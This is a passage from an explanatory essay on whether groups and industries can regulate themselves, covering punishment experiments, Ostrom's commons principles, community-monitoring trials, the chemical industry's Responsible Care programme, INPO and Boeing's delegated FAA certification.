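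In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the tokens but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second set, contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent while the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop only just small enough to be due to chance. So punishment usually made people contribute more, but on average the groups lost at least as much from punishing as they gained from the higher contributions.

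The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the first set, it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80 (43 per cent) in the most favourable part and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (44 per cent) in the least favourable. These are the study's best-known figures, but the researchers had only one group per condition at that stage and had to pool similar designs to get them. In the second set, which is more reliable, the best result was a gain of 29 per cent and the worst was again a loss of 44 per cent.

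Even this range is probably too wide, because the best and worst of 20 results are likely to be partly due to luck. The researchers estimated that only a little over a third of the variation between designs reflected real differences. There is still good evidence that punishment helps in some games and harms in others, but weaker evidence that the effects are as large as the extremes suggest.

The table shows what the model found about the conditions that matter.

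| Feature of the game | Effect on how well groups do with punishment |
|---|---|
| Players can chat | Better |
| Players can also reward one another | Better |
| The game lasts more rounds | Better if players can chat, though less so if they see one another's earnings |
| Tokens start in the common fund, and players decide what to take out | Better if players can take out any amount, worse if they must take all or nothing |
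| A contribution pays each player more | Slightly better |
| Fines cost more or less, or take more or less from the target | Almost none |

Whether a group could chat mattered most to the model's predictions. When the researchers scrambled that information, its errors grew by 60 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from scrambling where the tokens started and 11.5 per cent from scrambling the number of rounds.

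Letting players talk could prevent wasteful punishment. Suppose three contributors are angry with the same free rider, and each separately spends 5 tokens on fining him. They pay 15 tokens and he loses 45, so the group is 60 tokens poorer. A fine from just one of them would have taken 15 tokens from him, more than the 12 he gained by free riding, at a total cost of 20. Players who can talk can agree on who will impose the fine. They can also agree beforehand on what everyone should contribute, which makes it harder for the free rider to treat the fine as an insult and retaliate.

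This would also explain why longer games helped only when players could chat. Groups that agree on a rule early can benefit from it for many rounds without fining anyone, while groups that can't talk may just have more time to antagonize one another. Alsobay and colleagues suggest the part about early agreement, but only as a possibility.

Chat may matter less than it appears to, however. It raises cooperation even without punishment, and the model's adjustment for this relied on each design's result without punishment. In the first set of experiments, each of those results came from a single group, so it was a rough measure of how cooperative such groups usually are. The model's estimate of how much chat helps punishment may therefore include some of chat's direct effect on cooperation.

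Talk can also help players exploit the rules. The researchers excluded one group of 15 whose members used the chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding each other, round after round. The rewards were worth more than they cost, so the group earned many times what full cooperation would have brought.

Surprisingly, neither the size nor the price of fines had a clear effect, even though a larger fine should deter more people. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the penalty, or that their model fit random noise in the data. A third possibility is that larger fines deterred more free riding but also destroyed more money each time players used them, so the two effects cancelled out.

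People were bad at predicting these results. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results of the 20 new designs. The model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the results, while the average forecast of either group accounted for 5 per cent or less. The version in *Science* (2026) reports that the model beat each of the 553 forecasters. With only 20 designs, its lead over the academics' average forecast was not quite large enough to rule out chance. Still, people who run a club or trade association probably shouldn't trust their intuition about whether letting members fine one another will help.

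All players recruited from the main online pool lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Herrmann and colleagues had found very little antisocial punishment in Boston and Nottingham, so the same designs might well do worse in many other places. Players could also see, at no cost, what everyone had contributed. The chance of detection, p, in the condition for keeping a rule was therefore 1 in every game, whereas the main difficulty for many real groups is finding out who broke the rule.

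### When the players write the rules themselves

In nearly all of these games, the experimenter decided what penalties the players could use. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the players decide. They were AI agents running on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds and could propose rules, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving rose from 52.5 per cent without such rules to 75 per cent with them, but the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the share was 0 per cent without rules and 2.5 per cent with them, so self-government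 brought no clear benefit. The agents often proposed removing members to save the rest, then voted the proposals down. Because the software enforced every rule automatically, no agent had to give anything up to punish another. The experiment therefore tests whether a group can agree on rules, and provides little evidence about whether people would enforce them.

### What would settle the point

Experiments have largely established that many members will punish rule-breakers, even when it costs them money and they stand to gain nothing. They have not shown that members punish well enough to do without an outside enforcer, because few experiments compare the two on equal terms. A fair test would give some groups peer punishment and others an outside inspector who charges for the work and sometimes fines the wrong person. It would then compare how much money the groups have left after paying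 for enforcement.

The players would also need to face the difficulties that real groups do. They should have to pay to find out who cheated, and offenders should be able to learn who reported them and retaliate in later rounds. Players should also be able to talk, gossip and expel people, since Guala's evidence suggests that communities use these methods more than private fines. And the researchers would have to repeat the test in places like Athens and Muscat as well as Boston. If groups in all these places still kept more under their own enforcement than under the inspector, the argument that a group needs an outsider would be much weaker. If they did so only in countries with strong courts, that would support the view that self-regulation needs public authority behind it.

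Even that test would involve strangers and small sums. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers behind the 14-feature study, told MIT Sloan that there is "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". He advised policymakers to run the same kind of experiment in the setting they care about. For a fishery or forest, that means varying the rules among real users over several seasons, as the field trials of community monitoring have begun to do.

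## Do Ostrom's conditions cause success, or only accompany it?

Ostrom found clear boundaries, accountable monitors and small first fines in commons that had lasted for generations. If those features helped the commons to last, a government or charity could help a struggling village by encouraging it to adopt them. But if the features just tend to appear in villages that would have succeeded anyway, such help may achieve little. Studies of existing commons find that the features and success usually go together. In field trials, researchers have chosen at random which communities get help managing a resource, and have found more modest benefits.

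### How surviving commons can mislead

Suppose that 100 villages appoint monitors and 100 do not, that monitors make no difference, and that half of the villages in each group ruin their pasture. People write less about villages that failed, so suppose also that every success leaves a record but only one failure in ten does. Among villages with monitors, historians will then find 50 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 91 per cent. Anyone who looked only at those villages would conclude that monitors nearly always work. But the records of villages without monitors also contain 50 successes and 5 failures, so comparing the two groups would show that monitors made no difference.

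The comparison fails if the villages with monitors were different to begin with. Suppose that 80% of friendly villages and 20% of quarrelsome ones succeed, with or without monitors. If 90 of 100 friendly villages and 10 of 100 quarrelsome ones appoint monitors, 74 of the 100 villages with monitors will succeed, compared with 26 of the 100 without, even though monitors have no effect.

Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor objected in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another, and that this explained both why the groups could adopt her principles and why they could survive.

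Damage to a shared resource can also lead a village to appoint monitors. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community-managed forest systems in the Indian Himalaya and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already damaged. Suppose that villages with healthy forests, scoring 70 out of 100, hire nobody, while villages whose forests have fallen to 40 each hire a guard, who raises the score to 55. Guarded forests would then score 15 points lower than unguarded ones, even though each guard had raised the forest's score by 15 points.

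Agrawal also co-wrote an earlier study of forests in Kumaon, in the same mountains, which found the opposite pattern. Forests there were in better condition where villages hired a guard for more months of the year. Comparisons of existing villages can therefore overstate or understate what guards achieve, and nobody can tell which from the comparison alone.

### The record of 77 cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás checked Ostrom's list against 91 studies published since her book. They gathered the studies from academic databases, journals and a library at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies, each about the users of one resource or a few closely related ones.

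They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management, and a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They then recorded whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank if the author had not made this clear. They split three of the eight principles in two, partly because a group can have monitors who do not answer to it. The table gives the results and the number of cases they could not use for each principle.

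| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 14 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 35 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 47 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 55 |
| Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 28 |
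| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 14 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 39 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 41 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 35 |
| State recognises the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 26 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 26 |

Where monitors answered to the users, 96 per cent of cases succeeded, compared with 20 per cent where they did not. With graduated sanctions, 65 per cent succeeded, compared with 25 per cent without. If graduated sanctions had no connection with success, chance would produce a split as uneven as the one in the table about once in 50 tries. The split for accountable monitors would be far rarer.

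Missing data is a more serious problem. More than half of the 77 cases have no information on whether monitors were accountable. An author is more likely to mention who paid the guards if that seems to explain what happened, so the cases that leave it out may be the ones where it made little difference.

Suppose that 20 of those 39 cases had monitors who answered to the users, and that about half the cases succeeded with or without such monitors. Including all 39 would lower the success rate with such monitors from 96 to about 77 per cent and raise the rate without them from 20 to about 40 per cent. If about half also succeeded with or without graduated sanctions, the rate with sanctions would fall from 65 to about 58 per cent and the rate without them would rise from 25 to about 39 per cent. Both gaps would shrink by about half. The reviewers also left out cases with mixed results, which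 probably makes the remaining gaps look larger than they are.

When the reviewers disagreed with an author's interpretation, they used the author's, so the data reflect the authors' opinions rather than the reviewers' own. A researcher who knows Ostrom's list may look harder for accountable monitors after finding a thriving forest than after finding a bare hillside.

This worry is less serious because the review's support for the principles does not seem to come mainly from Ostrom's admirers. The reviewers rated how strongly each of the 91 studies supported the principles, from 1 to 5. The 60 studies that discussed the principles averaged 3.60, while the 31 that never mentioned them averaged 3.97. Two people rated each study and used the lower score if they disagreed, although they did not check all the individual cases this way.

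Recording a principle only as present or absent can also hide whether anyone acts on it. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one strictly applied them.

Cox and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, as tendencies rather than guarantees. They accepted that other things matter too, such as group size and links to outside markets, but did not think this weakened their results. They are right if the aim is to describe which features successful commons usually have, but their evidence isn't enough to show what would happen if a village adopted one of those features.

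### Conditions that work together

The effect of accountable monitors is also hard to separate from the effect of rules that suit local conditions, as two forests in the hills of Nepal show. At Jylachitti, local users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and overcutting was becoming a problem. But the municipality at Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected. This ban did not suit local conditions, and the overcutting may have had more to do with it than with who paid the guards.

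Cases that lack one principle often lack several, as most of the failed cases Ostrom studied did. The principles may also depend on one another. Whether a member keeps a rule depends partly on the expected loss from breaking it, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what a caught member loses. If better monitoring raises that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, and a caught member loses 150, the expected loss rises from 15 to 90. If a caught member loses only 10, it rises from 1 to 6, and few people will change their behaviour. Monitors could therefore be essential in one village but useless in another where caught members lose little.

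Later research supports this idea. A 2016 collection of papers, with contributions from Jacopo Baggio and colleagues, drew on more than 60 cases from around the world, according to Arizona State University's summary, *Learning how to share*. Successful groups tended to have most of the principles but did not need all of them. Some combinations went with success more often than others, and which combinations mattered depended on the context.

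Eight principles, each present or absent, can form 256 combinations. Sixty or 77 cases cannot cover them all, so most combinations have been observed rarely or never. Even a combination found in successful cases may not be the cause of their success, because friendly villages may find it easier to adopt all the principles at once.

### Bringing monitors to 400 communities

A trial can avoid that problem by choosing at random which villages get monitors. In the example of friendly and quarrelsome villages, about 50 of each would get them. Forty of those friendly villages and 10 of the quarrelsome ones would succeed, for a total of 50 out of 100. The same number would succeed without monitors, so the researchers would correctly conclude that monitors had no effect.

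Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined six trials of this kind. The trials introduced monitoring in 400 communities and used another 347 for comparison. They covered groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, polluted surface water in Chinese cities, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Charities or governments helped select local monitors, then trained and paid them to report on the resource. The monitors' findings went to the rest of the community through meetings, leaflets or posters.

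According to Purohit's brief of the same title, at least 80 per cent of the communities in five of the countries kept up the monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, partly because the measuring equipment did not work everywhere and the organisations running the programme had less presence locally. The researchers compared all the communities selected in the draw, whether or not they did the monitoring, with those not selected. If monitoring reduced use by 10 per cent where people carried it out, but only half of the selected communities did so, the comparison would find a reduction of 5 per cent.

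Across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource by what Slough and colleagues call a modest amount. Its effects were largest where overuse was worst. People also knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it. But monitoring had no consistent effect on their willingness to protect it, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

The trials are better evidence of cause and effect than the 77 cases, and they took place in communities that had not set up the monitoring themselves. The effect seems much weaker than the contrast between 27 successes in 28 and 2 in 10 would suggest, but the trials measured changes in use rather than success. If a forest regrows by 100 units of wood a year, a 6 per cent cut in use stops its decline when villagers have been taking 105 units, but only slows it when they have been taking 130. A modest change in use can therefore turn some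 failures into successes but not others. The trials lasted only 12 to 15 months, which is too short to show which communities would succeed.

### Forest patrols in Uganda

The Ugandan trial is an especially useful test of Ostrom's list because the villages already met most of her other conditions. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) covers 110 villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. The villages had clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. In three-quarters of the villages, someone patrolled the forest at least weekly, but most of the people patrolling were outsiders who did not answer to the villagers.

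The researchers randomly chose 60 villages to have monitors. Six residents of each were trained and paid to walk set paths into the forest every month for a year, recording felled trees, cut branches, grazing animals and charcoal kilns. The monitors presented the results at village meetings and displayed them on a poster.

Overall forest use did not measurably fall, with estimated effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In satellite images, each village with monitors appeared to lose about 450 square metres less forest in the monitored area, although this result was uncertain. But each was also associated with about 12,600 square metres of additional loss in nearby areas with little or no monitoring.

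Much of that second figure comes from two villages whose neighbours lost exceptionally large areas of forest. Without them, the estimated overall loss was much smaller, though still higher than in the comparison villages. When the researchers also counted trees on private land around people's homes, the overall effect was close to zero. It is therefore doubtful that monitoring increased total deforestation, but there is good reason to think some cutting moved elsewhere.

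Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute this to fear of penalties. Villagers' views about breaking the forest rules hardly changed, and the official rules did not change. Someone who wanted wood but feared the monitors could cut it in places they did not patrol. People in neighbouring villages may also have cut more, particularly if those villages had no arrangements for managing the forest.

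Households that attended the forest meetings thought penalties were more likely than households that stayed away did. This fits the explanation, but households chose whether to attend, and those already worried about the forest, or about getting caught, may have been the ones that went. The draw removed self-selection between villages, but not between households in the same village.

The result counts against the idea that these villages lacked only accountable monitors. It is weaker evidence against Ostrom's principle, because the researchers recruited and paid the monitors, and the villagers could not dismiss them the way Valencia's irrigators can dismiss a syndic. The National Forest Authority also still imposed most formal penalties. A year may be too short for villagers to change their rules or their sense of what is acceptable.

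### Better cooperation on worse land in Namibia

A programme in northern Namibia tried to build a whole system of self-management among cattle owners who share grazing land. Coppock, Crowley and colleagues (2021) report on a trial of it in *Cooperation in the Commons*. The researchers randomly chose 19 of 38 large zones to be eligible for the programme, then compared 52 grazing areas in those zones with 71 similar areas in the other 19.

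From 2010 to 2014, an outside organisation encouraged owners to combine their herds and move them between pastures according to a written plan, so that the grass could recover. Each participating community elected a committee of five to ten people to run the plan and manage a common fund, which the programme matched. The programme also offered training, helped owners buy breeding bulls and improved the water supply at 84 sites.

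The owners cooperated much more. When the programme ended, 50 per cent planned their grazing with others, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere, and 72 per cent combined their cattle with other people's, compared with 38 per cent. Eight of 13 social and behavioural indices had improved, including those for community governance and collective action. Most of the gains remained two years later, although the gain in collective action had fallen from 1.53 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust had not improved, and disputes over the new water supplies and reserved grass had become more common.

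Two years after the programme ended, four of the ten measures of the land's condition were worse than in the comparison areas and none was clearly better. In the dry season, when the reserved grass should have been most useful, grass and other soft-stemmed plants covered about 17 per cent of the ground, compared with 22 per cent in the comparison areas. The cattle were no more productive, and a survey three years after the programme found no improvement in household finances.

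Coppock and colleagues think the main reason was heavier grazing. In the wet season, about 25 per cent of sites in the programme areas were heavily grazed, compared with 13 per cent elsewhere. Participants did not seem to have acquired more cattle, but 23 per cent of herd owners in the programme areas reported uninvited herds on their land in the previous year, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the new water points and the grass that members had saved attracted other people's cattle. Participants faced the same problem as the divers of Puerto Peñasco, whose restraint left more for outsiders to take.

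The researchers also point out that damaged soil and grasses that regrow from seed each year may respond slowly to better management, especially where rainfall is erratic. This could explain why the land did not improve, but not why parts of it got worse. The uninvited herds explain that better, although the researchers did not test this directly. The programme's own water points may also have done some of the damage by making it easier to keep cattle in one place. The trial can't separate the effect of the water points from that of the committees and grazing plans.

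The researchers also found some direct evidence of self-selection. Grazing areas with strong social cohesion, existing water supplies and good mobile phone coverage were more likely to join the programme. Comparing participants with everyone else would have credited the programme with some of the advantages these communities already had. To avoid this, the researchers used the same characteristics to choose which areas to study in both sets of zones. Only 37 of the 52 areas in the programme zones had enrolled, so cooperation probably improved more among participants than the averages show.

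A defender of Ostrom can fairly reply that the Namibian herders lacked her first principle, a boundary that keeps others out. She had stressed that principle decades earlier, and the reports of uninvited herds fit this explanation. The same reply applies to Uganda, where villagers could reach forest that nobody was monitoring. But if every failure can be explained afterwards by finding a missing principle, the list can never be proved wrong. To test it properly, researchers would have to say before a trial which combination of principles should succeed.

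### A test of combinations

A better trial would randomly assign communities to receive monitors, an enforceable right to exclude outsiders, both or neither. Suppose 30 per cent of communities with neither keep their resource in good condition, compared with 35 per cent with monitors alone, 40 per cent with exclusion rights alone and 70 per cent with both. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 45 per cent, so this result would show that each measure makes the other more effective. If the last figure were instead close to 30 per cent, it would be hard to maintain that these two conditions cause success.

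The researchers would have to measure the surrounding area as well as the resource itself, or they could mistake cutting that has moved elsewhere for conservation. They would also need to continue long enough to see whether fish stocks or grasslands recover, which might take ten years or more. After some initial help, the communities should choose and pay their own monitors, because a monitor who depends on a research grant is not accountable to the users in Ostrom's sense.

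It would also help to run the trial separately in communities that had asked for help and in communities that had not. If monitors worked only in those that had asked, Singleton and Taylor would be largely right that something about the community must already be in place. If monitors worked equally well in both, outsiders could introduce them much more widely.

Researchers cannot test some conditions in a trial, because they cannot give a village centuries of shared history or make its members depend on one another. To study these, they could list a large number of commons now, record the rules and relations in each, and return every few years. They would then know about the groups that failed as well as those that lasted, and would have described each group's rules before knowing whether it survived.

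## Does self-regulation work when outsiders bear the harm?

The irrigators and herders policed one another to protect their own water and grass. Companies that all save money by polluting have no such reason to police one another, unless the public finds out and blames them as a group. The village cases are therefore a poor guide to whether an industry will protect outsiders.

Two American programmes offer better evidence. Chemical makers founded Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, and nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Responsible Care apparently did not reduce pollution, although it may have prevented some accidents. Nuclear plants became much more reliable under INPO, but they also had a government regulator that could shut them down.

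### A reputation that companies share

Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one can damage them all. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call this shared reputation a kind of commons. Governments may also hold a whole industry responsible. When US officials could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, the government charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

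A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police one another, but only up to a point. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by d. An accident costs the company at fault L and each of the other n − 1 companies s, and it does harm H to outsiders that no company pays for. The precaution is worth taking

- for the company alone if c < dL,
- for the industry as a whole if c < d(L + (n − 1)s),
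- for everyone affected if c < d(L + (n − 1)s + H).

Suppose that in an industry of 20 companies, an accident costs the company responsible 1,000 (L), each of the other companies 200 (s), and outsiders 10,000 (H), and that a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. A company thinking only of itself would pay up to 10 for the precaution. The 20 companies together would gain from it at any cost up to 48, so they have a reason to make it a rule. But the precaution is worth 148 once outsiders' losses count, so the industry would still reject worthwhile precautions that cost between 48 and 148.

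An industry can also protect its reputation without preventing any accidents. If a publicity campaign persuades people not to blame the other 19 companies, s falls to zero. The precaution is then worth only 10 to the industry, although an accident would hurt outsiders as much as before. Herders don't have this option, because publicity can't restore an overgrazed pasture.

Barnett and King used share prices to measure the shared loss from 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, in a study of 735 companies with chemical operations. Before the Bhopal leak, which killed thousands of people in December 1984, a typical accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal, the fall was about 1.1 per cent. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent on average over the whole period. In an industry of 20 companies of equal market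 value, if the company that had the accident lost 1.4 per cent and the others lost 1.1 per cent each, the other 19 together would lose about 15 times as much as it did.

After Responsible Care began, an accident at one company caused only negligible losses to others. This drop followed accidents at member companies, and it was as large for non-members as for members. Barnett and King suggest that members had reassured people by opening their plants to visitors and sharing information quickly after an accident. They also checked whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the change, and found no sign that they did. The programme probably protected the industry's reputation, since investors reacted more calmly, but this does not show that it protected the people living near the plants.

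### Responsible Care without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could do so by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

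Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the 1990s it never did. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was partly due to competition law, which limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

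In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether such a programme could work. It might, because executives could embarrass laggards at meetings, managers could adopt new values, and companies could teach one another cleaner methods. But polluters might join to improve their image, and members might adopt the codes only on paper.

King and Lenox analyzed the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far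 its emissions were above or below the prediction.

Companies that joined were already dirtier than others of similar size in the same business. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

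When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The results give no sign that membership helped, though the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

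Self-selection could explain the slower improvement. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this using pressure on a company's other plants. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. But that pressure should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

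A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution for a given number of employees. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's usual progress. A later estimate from a larger sample found an increase in toxicity-weighted pollution of about 16 per cent. The method fails if companies spread cleaner techniques from one plant to another, because the New Jersey pressure could then reduce emissions in Louisiana directly. But that would tend to make membership look more effective than it was, so it is unlikely to explain these results.

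### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result for safety. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for differences between the companies, the researchers estimated that members' plants would have had a rate of 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 per cent.

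The size of the correction is a reason for caution. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants actually had. The result is also only weakly significant, and the researchers found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

If the effect is real, Responsible Care may have helped companies do what was already in their interest, which would explain why it reduced accidents but not pollution. Accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, workers want to avoid getting hurt, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and a company gains little by cutting emissions that the law allows.

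### Adding outside certification

The association gradually put more pressure on its members. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that in 1996 the association gave them until the end of 1999 to adopt all the practices, and began telling a committee of its board which companies were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the results.

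A larger change came in 2005, when the association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and finds that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on accidents either, although serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

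What the auditors check helps explain this. In a draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but does not limit its pollution. A company with excellent procedures can still emit as much as the law allows. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors measured pollution, and a regulator could act on their findings.

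Chemical distributors adopted stricter rules than manufacturers did. Nash describes how the distributors' association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to let an outside firm review their policies, and nine more after it introduced compulsory inspections. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept this. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a distributor that failed the check could lose its suppliers. Nash's account shows that a trade association can expel members when their business partners care about the rules, but not that the stricter rules made distribution safer.

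### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, other nuclear companies realised that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Within the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that remark. It draws on well over 100 interviews and concludes that self-regulation transformed nuclear safety.

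INPO sends teams of experienced operators, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It rates the plants and shows chief executives how theirs compare, but does not publish the reports. If a plant's managers fail to fix a problem, INPO takes it to the company's board. Slides from the think tank CSIS indicate that this pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. After some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority.

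The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO's pressure. King and Lenox (2000) reported that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little success. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and the company's top executives left the following year.

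Insurers also put pressure on plants, because a plant's INPO rating affects its premium and coverage. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. US law also makes the owners of all reactors contribute to the damages if any reactor has a serious accident. If 100 reactors share a bill of $10 billion equally, each owes $100 million. In the earlier formula, this turns part of H, the harm to outsiders, into s, the loss to other companies. But the law capped each reactor's share at $5 million in 1979, so the fear of closure was probably a stronger reason for founding INPO.

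Safe operation also tends to be profitable. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, by the journalist Camacho (2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A company that prevents such shutdowns also sells more electricity, whereas a chemical company that installs a filter usually bears the cost without earning more. King and Lenox also note that there were few nuclear companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so they risked less by sharing what they knew.

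### How much credit INPO deserves

In the 1980s a typical US nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. The figure has been above 90 per cent in most recent years. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. These are signs of a well-run plant, and probably of a safer one.

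The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence for INPO than it seems. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for the 47 years since Three Mile Island, or about 4,700 reactor-years. If meltdowns happened once in every 5,000 reactor-years without INPO, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of having none in that time. The country has also had at least one narrow escape. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid had been corroding for years without INPO or the NRC noticing.

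Because every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. The NRC also introduced many new requirements after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement may have come from government regulation. But government supervision had gaps too. The campaign group POGO complained in 1996 that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made.

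After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation. Using self-regulation as a supplement is the safer lesson to draw from INPO, since nobody has seen how it would perform without the NRC.

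### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

A regulator with strong powers may still rely on a company to check itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with the aircraft maker Boeing. The FAA must certify every new type of aircraft in the United States, and since 2009 it has let a unit of Boeing employees do much of this work on its behalf. The FAA needs fewer staff and gets help from people who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays those people and decides whether to promote them.

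Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful without fully explaining the change to the FAA, and persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing had a strong reason to play down anything new about the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to it. Of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA and responded to an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure.

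The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding extra training. But such a loss deters managers only if they think a crash is likely. Part of an inspector's job is to warn managers about dangers they have overlooked or would rather not think about. That is difficult for an inspector whose career depends on those managers.

Since the crashes, the FAA has taken back some of the work and then returned part of it:

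- In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.
- A law passed in 2020 gave it more say over who joins Boeing's unit and barred managers from interfering with their work.
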